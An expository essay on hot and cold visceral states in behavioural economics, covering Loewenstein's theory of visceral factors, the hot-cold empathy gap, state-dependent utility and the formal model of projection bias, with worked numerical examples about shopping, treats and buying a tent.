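# Hot and Cold States: Visceral Factors, Projection Bias and Which Preferences Should Govern

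## What hot and cold states are

People want different things when they are hungry, frightened, in pain or craving a drug than when they are calm, and in each condition they tend to misjudge what they will want in the other. For example, someone shopping for the week's food while hungry on Monday evening might fill her trolley. After a large lunch on Thursday, she finds a third pizza in the freezer and cannot think why she bought it. Her tastes in food have barely changed, but she is no longer hungry.

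Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, grouped hunger, thirst, sexual desire, physical pain, moods and emotions, and drug cravings together as visceral factors. By definition, a visceral factor is pleasant or (more often) unpleasant in itself, and it changes how much a person wants particular things. Hunger is an unpleasant sensation that makes food attractive. Anger usually feels bad too, and it makes people want to act aggressively.

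Loewenstein distinguished visceral factors, such as hunger or a toothache, from tastes. On his account, tastes change slowly, through experience and reflection, and a change of taste alters behaviour permanently. Visceral factors rise and fall quickly with circumstances, such as the time since the last meal, without changing a person's dispositions. He also assigned them to different mechanisms in the brain. A taste is information in memory about what is worth having, while hunger or sleepiness belongs to the chemical regulation of the body. For the argument about whose preference should govern, the most important difference is that a person would clearly be better off without her toothache, everything else being equal, while whether she would be better off with different tastes is an abstract philosophical question.

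A hot state is a time when a visceral factor is strong, and a cold state is a time when it is weak or absent. These are the two ends of a scale, and much of ordinary life falls in between. The terms apply to one factor at a time, so a person with a toothache who has just eaten is in a hot state for pain and a cold state for hunger.

### The hot-cold empathy gap

The hot-cold empathy gap is people's failure, when in one state, to appreciate how they feel and act in the other. The word "empathy" fits even when the gap is within one person because, as Loewenstein argued, a person relates to her later self much as she relates to other people. In both cases she has to estimate the strength of a hunger or pain that she does not currently feel.

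The gap runs in two directions. In their research review *Changing Places*, Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) call it a cold-to-hot gap when people in a neutral state predict how they would react in an emotional one. For example, people who have just eaten a large meal overestimate how well they will resist tempting food once they are no longer full. The reverse is a hot-to-cold gap, as when a hungry person thinks that a big piece of chocolate cake would tempt her even after a heavy dinner. The Monday shopper makes this second mistake if she buys for the whole week as though Monday's appetite would last.

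Researchers have demonstrated the hot-to-cold gap less often than the cold-to-hot gap. Van Boven and his colleagues suspected that researchers choose to study it less because the cold-to-hot gap bears more directly on problems that arise in the heat of the moment, such as those involving addiction or sexual arousal. If they are right, the smaller number of demonstrations is only weak evidence that the hot-to-cold gap is smaller or rarer.

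People can also misjudge their past selves, as the puzzled shopper did on Thursday. Loewenstein reported a much graver case from Irena Scherbakowa, who had conducted hundreds of interviews with victims of Stalin's terror. Some of them had betrayed friends or family, or confessed to crimes they had not committed, after interrogators kept them from sleeping or made them stand in one position for hours. Scherbakowa thought the memory may have haunted them partly because, years later and in comfort, they could not understand why they had given in to methods that seemed so mild. This is an interviewer's impression and not a test, but it illustrates the harm that a cold-to-hot gap towards the past can do. The opposite gap, hot-to-cold, appears in depression. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) draws on a clinical literature that describes depressed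 people as extending their present misery over the past as well as the future, so that they can neither remember feeling better nor imagine it.

People can also misjudge others who are in a different state from their own. A teacher who feels no nerves may criticise a frightened student's presentation too harshly, and a policy maker who has never craved a drug may write rules that assume addicts have more control over their habit than they do. People in a hot state make similar mistakes. In Loewenstein's example, a parent who is hot from carrying a baby finds it hard to see that the baby might not be hot.

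The same error may turn up in judgements about oneself and about strangers because, as Van Boven and colleagues proposed, people estimate a stranger's reaction in two steps. They first ask how they themselves would react in the stranger's situation, then adjust for the differences they see between the stranger and themselves. If people do this, a mistake about their own reaction carries over into their estimate of the stranger's, however well they adjust for differences. In one of the team's studies, participants read about three hikers who had to go without food for several days in the Alaskan backcountry and described what the hikers must have thought and felt. Afterwards, 79 percent said explicitly that they had imagined themselves in the hikers' place. The participants were students at a university known for its outdoor life, so they may have found it unusually easy to picture themselves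 lost in the wilderness. A follow-up with stories about testicular cancer and a dangerous childbirth partly addressed this concern, because both men and women reported putting themselves in the protagonist's place even when the experience was physically impossible for them.

### Tastes that depend on the state

Economists have a compact way to write down the fact that the same thing is worth more to a person at one time than at another. They let *u(c,s)* stand for the value, or utility, that a person gets from consuming *c* when she is in state *s*. This is state-dependent utility. Bushong (2025), in *Making Choices over Time*, a set of lecture slides, gives the plainest possible instance:

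*u*(pie, hungry) > *u*(pie, full).

A pie adds more to a person's utility when she is hungry than when she is full, but this does not mean that she is better off hungry, since hunger is unpleasant in its own right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her utility without a pie is 0 when full and −4 when hungry, and that her utility with a pie is 2 when full and 6 when hungry. Without a pie, she is worse off by 4 when hungry, which is the direct unpleasantness of a visceral factor. The pie also raises her utility by 10 when she is hungry but by only 2 when she is full. This second difference is the effect on wanting, and it guides her choice. If the pie's price is equivalent to 5 units of utility, she should buy it if she will be hungry when she eats it, but not if she will be full.

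Both letters cover more than the example shows. Loewenstein and colleagues count as consumption any present experience that affects well-being, such as living with noise, owning an object or being a dialysis patient. The state can be hunger or a mood, but it can also be how accustomed the patient has become to dialysis, or how addicted someone has become through past smoking. Hot and cold states are therefore the fast-changing, bodily states among those that *s* can describe.

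The notation does not imply that a person makes a mistake when her wants change with her state. She may be responding well to her circumstances. Loewenstein, whose essay is mostly about self-destructive behaviour, grants that it makes sense to eat when hungry and to take painkillers when in pain. It would be a mistake to eat the same dinner whether or not one had just eaten another. So a difference between what a person wants in a hot state and in a cold one is not by itself evidence that either preference is faulty.

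### Changed wants, misprediction and loss of control

A person in one state can disagree with herself in another for three different reasons, which people tend not to distinguish when they talk about temptation. The shopper can illustrate all three.

Suppose on Monday she buys a sandwich at the shop and eats it immediately. If she had gone after lunch, she would not have wanted it. Her wants changed with her state, but she acted on them while they lasted, so she has nothing to regret.

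Now suppose that she is shopping for Thursday. She has to predict what she will want then, and she can get this wrong even if all her wants are sensible. In the numerical example, the pie will add 2 if she eats it when full. If her present hunger leads her to guess 6, she will pay 5 for it and end up worse off. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin call this kind of error projection bias. People foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how much they will change, and the three economists give a formula for the size of the error. They interpret the folk wisdom about shopping on an empty stomach, which several studies support, as an example of this bias, because hungry people act as if their future taste for food will reflect their present hunger. *State-dependent preferences, projection and attribution bias* (Schilbach 2020), a lecture for economics students at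 MIT, also treats changes in preference and the prediction of those changes as separate topics. As the sandwich example shows, a person's preferences can change without her making a prediction error.

Finally, suppose that she has resolved to give up chocolate, still thinks the resolution right, and eats a bar on the way home while telling herself that she should not. She is acting against her own judgment at that moment, not on a mistaken forecast. Loewenstein described such cases as a gap between a thing's actual value, which a person's behaviour implies, and its desired value, which reflects what she sees as in her own interest. He sets out seven propositions about visceral factors that predict when the gap will appear. He gives the example of Charlie T, a former heroin addict whose urine test showed that he had suddenly used the drug again after a long break. In the account that Loewenstein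 took from Avram Goldstein's book on addiction, an irresistible craving overwhelmed Charlie, and he rushed out to find heroin although he knew at the time that doing so was disastrous for him.

It is debatable whether anyone ever really acts against what he wants. In one sense Charlie wanted heroin more than anything else, and an economist who infers preferences from choices would say that his preference had simply changed. Goldstein insisted that a decision to use, however vague, always comes before relapse, because he held drug users accountable for what they do. Loewenstein replied that Goldstein's own adjectives for the decision, "impulsive" and "inchoate", showed how hard that position is to maintain. The disagreement arises partly because "want" can mean either a craving or a considered judgement. Loss of control is a conflict between these two at a single moment, and it can't be detected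 if a person's actions are the only evidence allowed of what he wants.

Misprediction and loss of control can look alike from outside, because both lead to broken plans. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin gave the example of a stressed undergraduate who underestimates how addictive cigarettes are. She starts smoking, planning to stop when she graduates, but continues after graduation. On their model, she always does what seems best to her at the time, and she abandons her plan because her tastes changed more than she expected. Her behavior could easily be mistaken for weakness of will.

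Misprediction and self-control problems differ in whether a person can be aware of them at the time. Someone making a misprediction cannot know it, since she would then correct the forecast, whereas someone with a self-control problem may understand it fully. The same authors drew this contrast with hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people give extra weight to whatever is immediate and so reverse their own plans as a reward comes close. People can be fully aware that they have such preferences. The authors also allowed for an intermediate case, in which a shopper may know that she always overbuys when hungry and still believe, each Monday, that this time she really will want three pizzas.

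The distinction matters in practice because it affects what would help. A shopper with better information about Thursday's appetite would put the pizzas back. Better information would not have helped Charlie T, who already had enough. He needed something to keep him from using heroin when the craving came, and he would have had to arrange it in a cold state, when people tend to underestimate the craving. Misprediction can therefore leave people unprotected against a loss of control they could have prevented.

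"Divided self" is a convenient label for all these patterns, but it doesn't imply that two agents share one body. Van Boven and colleagues wrote that it is "as if" an emotionally aroused person were a different person from the same individual when calm, and the comparison was about how hard it is to understand one condition while in the other. In *You are both one self and many selves*, the philosopher Luke Roelofs distinguishes the personas that emerge from a mind's processes from the substrate beneath them, which remains one even when several personas conflict. The notation *u(c,s)* involves even less division, since it describes one person whose valuations vary with their state.

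### Which preference should count

When a person's wants vary with her state, anyone trying to act in her interest, including herself, may have to choose between them. Read and van Leeuwen's *Predicting Hunger* (1998) proposed that when a decision has later consequences, the preferences that matter are the ones the person will have when those consequences occur. This seems right for the shopping example. The shopper will eat Thursday's food on Thursday, so she should choose it based on her appetite that day rather than her hunger on Monday.

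The rule helps less when one act has consequences in both states, because each preference then prevails during some of them. A dose of heroin relieves the craving within minutes, while the craving still governs what the user wants, but its harms fall over the following weeks, when he will often be calm and wish he had abstained. The distorting effect of hot states on judgement isn't enough reason to follow the calm preference, because the empathy gap affects people in cold states too, and they misjudge how bad the craving or the pain will be. Autonomy, a person's claim to run her own life, is at stake as well as rational choice. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observed that people's values can change abruptly or for a short while, from outside causes or from within, and that philosophers have hardly begun to ask what such changes mean for autonomy.

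Some conflicts between hot and cold states are easy to resolve. If the conflict comes from a bad forecast, a better one removes it. If the person in the hot state already agrees that she is acting badly, she herself judges that her hot preference should not govern. It is harder to say whether the calm or the aroused preference should count when a person foresees both states accurately, does in each what she then thinks best, and still wants in one what she rejects in the other.

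## Loewenstein's theory of visceral factors

Loewenstein's theory makes two claims about visceral factors such as hunger and pain. A visceral factor that someone feels now has a disproportionate effect on what she does, and it crowds out almost every goal except relieving it. A visceral factor that she will feel later, that she felt in the past, or that somebody else is feeling has too little effect. Loewenstein granted that nothing in the mathematics stops an economist from treating these factors as one more influence on a person's tastes. But he argued in *Out of Control* that doing so would hide what most needs explaining, which is that people often knowingly act against what they take to be their own interest.

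Loewenstein distinguished visceral factors from tastes because they affect well-being directly, vary with circumstances, change quickly and depend on the chemistry of the body. As evidence that visceral factors share this chemistry, he noted that fluoxetine appeared to moderate overeating, compulsive shopping, phobias and drug addiction. This is weak evidence, since one drug can help with several disorders through different mechanisms. He also accepted that tastes and visceral factors influence each other. For example, someone who likes barbecued chicken gets hungry at the smell of charcoal and tomato sauce, and eating the chicken while hungry makes them like it more.

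### How strong factors narrow attention

As a visceral factor grows stronger, it narrows a person's attention to the good that would relieve it, to the present, and to herself.

Addiction shows this narrowing to one good most clearly. Loewenstein cited a report on cocaine users who, during a binge, thought about almost nothing except the drug and stopped caring about food, sleep, family or even survival. In economic terms, they would give up nearly any amount of other goods for a little more cocaine.

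Loewenstein thought that visceral factors narrow people's focus to the present mainly when they can satisfy the need immediately. A hungry person will tend to take a small meal now over a better one tomorrow, even if she expects to be just as hungry tomorrow. But he thought her hunger would probably not affect her choice between money now and money later, as long as she could not buy food with the money. It would also make little difference to her choice between food tomorrow and food the day after.

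In *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, Skrynka and Vincent (2019) tested whether hunger makes people less patient only about food. Fifty students chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones up to a year later, once after eating and once after a ten-hour fast. The rewards were hypothetical amounts of food, money or music downloads. Fasting made the students less patient about all three, but most of all about food. A later review, *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, reports standardized effect sizes (the average change relative to the spread of scores) of 1.73 for food, 0.84 for money and 0.83 for music. Using their own model, Skrynka and Vincent estimated the spillover from food to other goods at about 25 percent.

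The larger effect on food supports Loewenstein's theory, but the spillover to other rewards does not fit a strict version of it. The spillover to money is easy to explain, because money buys food, but the spillover to music downloads is harder to explain. Studies of deprivation have conflicting results, as the review's title indicates, and one experiment with hypothetical rewards can't settle how far the narrowing spreads. Moods are even harder to fit into the theory. Loewenstein counted them as visceral factors, but a good mood is not obviously linked to a desire for any particular thing, and the research that *Carpe Diem?* summarises has mixed results on whether good moods make people more or less patient.

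Loewenstein relied partly on a friend's story about a transatlantic flight to support his claim that visceral factors narrow people's focus to themselves. The plane dived suddenly, only about half of the oxygen masks dropped, and passengers fought over them. He thought it likely that people who grabbed a mask from a neighbour's child knew they were breaking their own moral code, but this is a guess about strangers in a second-hand story. Milder conditions may not have the same effect. Häusser, Stahlecker and colleagues (2019) concluded that acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality.

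### From mild to overwhelming

Loewenstein did not think visceral factors are harmful in general. Someone who is slightly sleepy may sensibly leave work early to catch up on rest. At an intermediate level of sleepiness, she sleeps in when she had meant to get up, and she may start putting her alarm clock across the room. At the highest level, she falls asleep at the wheel without deciding to. Similarly, mild fear leads people to take precautions, while extreme fear makes them panic or freeze.

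Loewenstein used this scale to explain when people call themselves irrational. At low intensities, they feel that they are acting reasonably, and at the highest, they don't feel that they are deciding at all. They call themselves irrational at intensities in between, where they are aware of doing what they think they shouldn't and afterwards say things like "I don't know what got into me". Decision theorists usually use "irrationality" to mean breaking a formal rule of consistent choice, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

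The scale also explains how the same drives can be useful and destructive. Children born unable to feel pain need constant watching because they have no warning of injury. But evolution favours reproduction, not happiness, so an unpleasant signal can persist even though it becomes harmful at high intensity. *A Visceral Account of Addiction* (1999), a chapter that extends the theory, pairs each drive with a disorder: fear with phobias, hunger with overeating, and drug craving with addiction.

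Loewenstein went further and argued that visceral factors can drive behaviour without any deliberation. One of his examples is a brain-surgery patient who told her examiner at lunchtime that she was not hungry and did not want a steak. When she saw other patients eating a few minutes later, she pushed them aside and stuffed food into her mouth with both hands. Afterwards she again denied being hungry. The case shows eating without a decision, at least in someone with an altered brain. It fits his definition less well, because a visceral factor is supposed to feel pleasant or unpleasant in itself, and this patient reported no such feeling.

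### The seven propositions

Loewenstein set out the theory as seven propositions. He chose that word to emphasise that they were tentative, although each had some support from existing research.

Loewenstein's notation adds a delay to the state-dependent utility *u(c,s)*. He writes *v(x, a, t)* for the value of consuming *x* after a delay *t*, when the relevant visceral factor will be at level *a*. Here *v* is actual value, which the person's behaviour implies, and *v*ᵈ is desired value, which she sees as in her interest. The level *a*\* is a natural zero, at which going without the good neither helps nor hurts her, and *a*′ is a stronger level than *a*.

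**Proposition 1** is that the gap between actual and desired value grows as the immediate visceral factor gets stronger:

If *a*′ > *a* > *a*\* and *v*ᵈ(*x*′, *a*′, 0) = *v*ᵈ(*x*, *a*, 0), then *v*(*x*′, *a*′, 0) > *v*(*x*, *a*, 0).

Suppose a woman thinks one extra hour in bed when she is exhausted would do her as much good as two extra hours when she is mildly tired. According to the proposition, she will give up more for the one hour when exhausted than for the two hours when mildly tired. Her desired value already allows for exhausted people's greater need for sleep, so the proposition concerns only the amount she would give up beyond that value.

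**Proposition 2** is that future visceral factors produce little gap between the value people plan to place on something and the value they think it should have:

If *a*′ > *a* > *a*\* and *v*ᵈ(*x*′, *a*′, *t*) = *v*ᵈ(*x*, *a*, *t*), then *v*(*x*′, *a*′, *t*) ≈ *v*(*x*, *a*, *t*), for *t* > 0.

The evening before, the same woman can give tomorrow's sleepiness whatever weight she thinks right, so she puts the clock across the room. Similarly, a smoker may have a last cigarette and set off into the wilderness without any more, while his future craving is only a thought. Rick and Loewenstein (2008) describe expected emotions in the same way in *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*: an investor can imagine her disappointment if a share falls, but she does not feel it when she buys.

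Loewenstein explained this proposition in two ways that are hard to reconcile. He wrote that people are free to give future feelings whatever weight they think appropriate, but also that they give them little weight, as when women plan to give birth without anaesthesia and then ask for it in labour. The formula compares a plan only with the planner's own view of her interest. If she underestimates the pain in both, the plan will match her view even though both are wrong.

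**Proposition 3** concerns patience. If a visceral factor becomes stronger both now and later, people will value immediate consumption more relative to delayed consumption:

If *a*′ > *a* and *v*(*x*, *a*, 0) = *v*(*x*′, *a*, *t*), then *v*(*x*, *a*′, 0) > *v*(*x*′, *a*′, *t*).

Suppose someone will be mildly hungry today and tomorrow and has no preference between a small meal today and a large one tomorrow. If she were ravenous on both days instead, she would take the small meal today. Researchers can test the formula from choices alone because it does not include desired value.

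**Proposition 4** is that a present visceral factor mildly affects decisions about a future in which it will be gone. Examples are the hungry grocery shopper and someone with a cold who cancels appointments for later in the week, when she turns out to have recovered. In the notation above, value depends only on the visceral factor at the time of consumption, so Loewenstein suggested adding today's level as a further term to capture this effect. He thought the effect was probably minor compared with the other six, although it later became central to the model of projection bias.

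**Proposition 5** is that people underestimate how much visceral factors will affect their own future behaviour. Loewenstein compared this with a study in which people learned that most participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments had given what they believed were powerful electric shocks. Most people in the study still thought they would have refused.

Propositions 2 and 5 imply opposite effects on self-control. The misery of getting up tomorrow feels unreal, so people find it easy to commit themselves to it by moving the alarm clock away from the bed. But someone who doesn't expect to sleep in will see no reason to move it. Loewenstein described both effects but gave no way to tell which would be stronger in a particular case.

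**Proposition 6** is that people gradually forget how strongly visceral factors influenced them, so their past behaviour comes to puzzle them. Loewenstein's main evidence was about memory for pain. In a survey by the psychologist Stephen Morley, 41 percent of people could recall nothing of how a past pain had felt. The rest could recall at least some aspect of it, but nobody felt the pain again when remembering it. This supports the proposition only indirectly, because people might remember that a pain was severe, and that it changed what they did, without being able to feel it again. In about half of the studies that asked women to rate the childbirth pain they remembered, the women recalled it accurately or exaggerated it slightly, and in the other half they understated it.

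**Proposition 7** extends the first six to other people, who take the place of one's future or past self. Loewenstein illustrated most of the theory with the novelist William Styron's memoir of depression. Before Styron became ill himself, two severely depressed friends visited him, and he found their behaviour baffling.

### The contrast with hyperbolic discounting

When Loewenstein wrote, hyperbolic discounting was the dominant explanation of impulsiveness. In the simple version that he discussed, a person values a plan at

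*u*(*x*₀) + *γδu*(*x*₁) + *γδ*²*u*(*x*₂).

Here *δ* is the ordinary discount for each period of waiting, and *γ*, which is less than 1, is an extra discount on everything that is not immediate. In an invented example, *δ* is 0.9, *γ* is 0.6, a small treat is worth 10, and a large one, available a day later, is worth 15. When both are still some days away, the person prefers the large treat, because 0.9 × 15 is 13.5, which is more than 10. Once the small treat is available immediately, the large one is worth only 0.6 × 0.9 × 15, or 8.1, and the person takes the small one.

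Hyperbolic discounting explains why people abandon their plans as a reward gets close, and hundreds of experiments on humans and other animals have found roughly this pattern. But the formula treats all goods alike, whereas people are much more impulsive about some things than others, especially when they are hungry, aroused, angry or afraid. It also has no term for sight or smell. Some biscuit shops vent the smell of baking into the shopping centre, which makes people more likely to buy even though the biscuits are no closer in time. On Loewenstein's account, the smell makes people hungry, and their hunger raises the value of eating now.

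Loewenstein used Walter Mischel's experiments on children to distinguish his theory of visceral factors from a discounting theory. Each child waited alone in a room and could ring a bell at any time to get a less attractive prize. If the child held out until the experimenter came back, the prize was better. Loewenstein argued that, on a discounting theory, having the better prize in view should help the child to wait. If the sight of food increases hunger, it should make waiting harder. Children found it harder to wait when either prize was in front of them. A photograph of the better prize helped them to wait, as did imagining chocolate bars as little brown logs.

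These results fit the visceral theory well, but they are less damaging to hyperbolic discounting than Loewenstein suggested. The discounting formula does not specify what happens when a prize is visible, so a defender could add that the sight of food raises its immediate value. Loewenstein also interpreted the experiments after the fact and inferred the children's hunger from the situation.

A cleaner test, based on Proposition 3, would be to make people hungrier by the same amount now and later, while leaving the delay unchanged. If hunger multiplies the value of food equally at both times, the discounting formula predicts no change in their choices, while Loewenstein's theory predicts that more of them will eat now. Skrynka and Vincent controlled only the students' present hunger, and a student who has fasted for ten hours but expects to eat normally next week has a good reason to want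 food sooner.

The two theories also overlap. Loewenstein cited research on animals in which expecting an imminent reward was enough to set off something like appetite. So a short delay may make people impulsive because it arouses them, and much of the evidence for hyperbolic discounting would then fit his theory too. This argument risks circularity, because if a short delay fails to produce impulsiveness, a defender can always say that it didn't arouse any appetite. To avoid this, researchers have to measure or manipulate the visceral factor separately, for example by counting hours without food, as Loewenstein proposed.

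Studies of everyday behaviour offer some indirect support for Loewenstein's theory. Delaney and Lades (2015) noted that people's preference for immediate money in financial tasks has only small correlations with behaviours such as credit card borrowing and obesity, and none with some others. They considered their main result consistent with the idea that lapses of self-control come from unexpected changes in hunger, thirst and similar states, which questions about money do not cause. Lempert and Phelps (2015), in *The malleability of intertemporal choice*, concluded that people's patience depends heavily on context, including the state they are in and how someone else frames the choice.

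### When does a person judge her own interest?

Without the concept of desired value, Loewenstein could describe what people do in hot states but could not say that it departs from their self-interest. He defined desired value only in a footnote, and he did not specify when a person judges what is in her interest. The expression *v*ᵈ(*x*, *a*, 0) includes how hungry she will be when she eats, but not how hungry she is when she judges.

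She may judge in the heat of the moment, as people do in Loewenstein's most striking cases. While Styron was depressed, he had an almost overwhelming desire to kill himself, but he recognised that this was not in his interest and sought psychiatric help. Charlie T likewise knew, while he was looking for heroin, that using it was a disaster. If desired value is the judgement people make while they are hot, the theory does not favour the calm state, because the hot person already agrees that she is acting badly.

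Strong feelings can change people's judgement as well as their behaviour. Loewenstein described a study by Ron Gold, who asked gay men to recall an occasion when they had had unprotected sex, pick out the justifications they had had in mind at the time, and consider how reasonable these seemed now. Of these men, 17 percent went on to have unprotected anal intercourse two or more times, compared with 42 percent of a control group and 41 percent of men who had seen educational posters. The men's memories may be inaccurate, but if they believed their justifications at the time, they saw little conflict between their actions and their own interest. In such cases the gap between actual and desired value could shrink as arousal rises, contrary to proposition 1.

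The alternative is that desired value is the judgement she makes when calm. Proposition 1 then holds even if she convinces herself in the hot state that her behaviour is right, because it compares that behaviour with her calm judgement. But proposition 2 becomes almost trivial, since we would expect the plans she makes when calm to match the judgement she makes when calm. The theory would also favour the calm state by definition, since any disagreement between the two states would count as an error made in the hot state.

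Loewenstein seems to have leaned towards this second interpretation. He wrote that a person's far-sighted assessment of her interest changes much less over time than her impulses do, and that it can "in a sense" represent her tastes with visceral factors removed as far as possible. He also observed that self-control nearly always works in one direction. For example, people who sleep in hardly ever disable the next day's alarm so that they can sleep in again.

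These observations show that calm judgements are stable, but not that they are right, since someone may consistently underrate pain whenever she isn't in pain. Loewenstein held that rational choice must take visceral factors into account, and a standard that removed them would undervalue painkillers. He also gave an example in which the cold state is at fault. Many married couples enjoy sex when they have it but seldom initiate it, perhaps because people who are not aroused find it hard to imagine being aroused. He suggested they might do better to follow a rule than their feelings at the moment. In an interview with Futrelle (2011), *How your emotions can cost you money*, he said the problem is often that people are unemotional now and don't appreciate how emotional they will be.

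Loewenstein did not believe that calm people are always right, but his notation cannot represent a mistaken desired value. He pointed out that his explanation of impulsiveness requires only proposition 3, which predicts that people will switch to the immediate reward without settling whether they are wrong to do so. Giving the calm judgement authority therefore requires a separate argument.

### Affect and deliberation

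In 1996 Loewenstein was sceptical of models that divide a person into several selves. These models treat self-control as a kind of bargaining, but a person cannot reward or punish her past selves, and her impulsive selves never seem to help one another. He also complained that the selves were only metaphors, which made them hard to connect with research on the brain.

In the later paper *The Heat of the Moment*, Loewenstein and the economist Ted O'Donoghue (2007) instead describe behaviour as the result of an interaction between two kinds of mental process. Deliberative processes assess options against a person's broad goals, while affective processes include emotions and drives. The affective processes respond first and are influenced mainly by short-term outcomes. The deliberative processes take both short-term and long-term outcomes into account, and can moderate the affective response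 through willpower.

Bhatia, O'Donoghue and Loewenstein (2015), in *Modeling the interplay between affect and deliberation*, published a later version of the model. According to the account in Diederich (2023), *A Dynamic Dual Process Model for Binary Choices*, it gives the value of an option as

*V* = *U* + *h*(*W*, *σ*) · *M*.

*U* is the option's value to the deliberative system and *M* is its value to the affective system. The weight *h* falls as willpower, *W*, increases and rises with other demands on the person's attention, *σ*. Both systems discount delayed rewards, but the affective system discounts them more, especially when feelings are intense.

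In the earlier example, the two treats were worth 10 now and 15 tomorrow. Suppose the deliberative system counts tomorrow's treat at nine-tenths of its value, or 13.5, and the affective system counts it at one-fifth, or 3. If *h* is 0.3, the immediate treat scores 10 + 3 = 13 and the delayed one scores 13.5 + 0.9 = 14.4, so the person waits. If she is tired or distracted and *h* rises to 1, the scores are 20 and 16.5, so she takes the treat now. The 1996 theory explained lapses mainly by the strength of the craving. This model adds that the same craving can have different effects depending on what else the person is dealing with.

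The affective system can help people resist temptation as well as lead them into it. In *We Can Do This the Easy Way or the Hard Way*, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2006) argued that people learn to feel guilt and fear when they give in to temptation, which makes them feel the future harm of an indulgence immediately. A dieter who feels guilty at the first mouthful may stop. If she eats anyway, she suffers the guilt as well as the harm to her health. Guilt can also spread to harmless activities, such as eating ordinary meals. They concluded that policy makers should count both kinds of guilt as real harm. Loewenstein had already described using one feeling to counter another in his own life. On long night drives, he stayed awake by imagining telling his friend's parents that their son had died in a crash.

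Diederich objected that most two-system theories are only verbal, so researchers can attribute a choice to either system after seeing it. The model above is more precise, but it simply adds two values together, and she argued that this makes it questionable whether there are two systems at all. It also leaves out how long each system takes, although speed is supposed to be one of the main differences between them. The willpower term is a problem too because, as Ainslie observed, writers assume such different things about willpower that they are not discussing the same thing. Some think of it as finding reasons that outweigh the temptation, and others as preventing oneself from reconsidering.

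It is also unclear where to draw the line between hot and cold states. Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Neuroeconomics*, distinguished affective from cognitive processes and, separately, automatic from controlled ones. A person who spends weeks planning revenge is both emotional and highly controlled, so a single contrast between hot impulse and cool reflection describes her poorly. Volz and Hertwig (2016) argued that whether an emotion is rational depends on how well it fits the environment.

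The philosopher Chandra Sripada gives a reason to keep the division. In *The Puzzle of Synchronic Self-Control and the Divided Mind*, he considers someone who uses willpower to resist a temptation at its strongest. She seems to want most to give in and, at the same moment, to want most to resist, which looks impossible if she has a single ranking of her desires. Sripada proposes that deliberative and emotional motivation belong to separate systems, each with its own strongest desire. Loewenstein's 1996 theory requires only that a person can be more strongly moved to do something than she thinks it is worth, which could happen in one undivided mind.

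## Projection bias as a formal model

Loewenstein's fourth proposition, that a present feeling affects decisions about a time when the feeling will have passed, had no formula in 1996. Loewenstein and colleagues supplied one in 2003 and applied it beyond bodily drives, to saving, shopping and the ownership of coffee mugs.

Suppose a person is now in state *s′* and wants to know how much utility she will get from consuming *c* later, when she will be in state *s*. The true answer is *u(c,s)*. Under what the three economists call simple projection bias, she predicts

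*ũ(c,s|s′)* = (1 − α) *u(c,s)* + α *u(c,s′)*.

In the model, a person's prediction of the utility she will get from something is a weighted average of the utility it will actually give her and the utility it would give her in her present state. The weight on the present-state utility is α.

In the earlier example, a pie added 10 to the shopper's utility when she was hungry and 2 when she was full. Because she was hungry on Monday, she guessed that it would add 6 on Thursday. That guess corresponds to an α of 0.5, since 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.

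If α were 0, she would correctly predict 2. If α were 1, she would predict 10, as though Monday's hunger were going to last. Values outside this range would describe different errors. With an α above 1, she would expect to want the pie even more once she was full, and with a negative α, she would exaggerate how much fullness would put her off. The economists knew of one possible case in which people get the direction of change wrong. People seem to expect to get used to noise, but they become, if anything, more irritated by it.

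The shopper knows that she will be full on Thursday but underestimates how much fullness will reduce her taste for pie. In a 2002 version of the paper, Loewenstein and colleagues suggested that people may predict their future tastes by starting from their current ones and adjusting too little. They compared this with the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how much of their own knowledge others share.

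### Why plans fall apart

A person with projection bias plans by adding up the utilities she predicts for each future date and choosing the plan with the highest total. She behaves as a fully rational person would, except that some of her predictions are wrong. When her state changes, her predictions change too, and a different plan may then have the highest total. Her true preferences have not changed, since each thing would still give her the same utility in each state. But at every date her current predictions seem correct to her, so she expects to carry out the plan and is surprised when she later abandons it.

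Loewenstein and colleagues proved that a person who mispredicts her future utility will still keep to her plan if the difference in utility between any two options is the same in every state. For example, the undergraduate smoker described earlier may underestimate how much smoking will damage her health. If the damage will be the same whether or not she smokes after graduation, this error won't affect her decision to stop, though starting may still have been a mistake. Her plan fails only because she also underestimates her craving, which changes how much better smoking seems than not smoking.

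### Buying a tent

The economists' simplest application is to durable goods, which people buy on one day and use on many others. Suppose a tent will last for *D* days, starting the day after purchase, and its value to the buyer varies randomly from day to day around an average of *m̄*. The price, *P*, is measured as the utility she could have got by spending the money on other things. The tent's expected net value is therefore *Dm̄* − *P*.

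On the day she visits the shop, having a tent feels worth *m₁*. She projects part of this feeling onto every later day, so she expects each of them to bring her (1 − α)*m̄* + α*m₁*. Over *D* days, the net value she perceives is

*Dm̄* + α*D*(*m₁* − *m̄*) − *P*.

The middle term is her error. It is positive when the tent seems more attractive than usual and negative when the tent seems less attractive. The error is larger for a tent that lasts longer, because she makes the same mistake in valuing each day of use.

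Suppose the tent will last 50 days, its average daily value is 4, the price is 220 and α is 0.4. These numbers are invented, although Read and van Leeuwen's results on hungry office workers imply a roughly similar α. The tent's value minus its price is 50 × 4 − 220 = −20, so she should not buy it. But on a sunny Saturday, when a day's use feels worth 6, projection bias adds 0.4 × 50 × (6 − 4) = 40 to her estimate. She now expects a net gain of 20 and buys the tent.

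The bias can also stop her from buying something she should. If the price were 180, buying the tent would leave her 20 better off. On a wet day when the tent feels worth only 2, the error lowers her estimate of that gain by 40, to −20, so she doesn't buy it. If she had only one chance to buy, she could make either mistake.

Most shoppers have more than one chance to buy, which makes overbuying much more likely than underbuying. At a price of 220, the woman will buy the tent on any day when it feels worth 5 or more. If one visit in ten falls on such a day, the chance that she buys it within twenty visits is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. At a price of 180, she will fail to buy it only if it feels worth less than 3 on every visit. If it feels that way on one visit in ten, the chance that it does on three visits in a row is one in a thousand.

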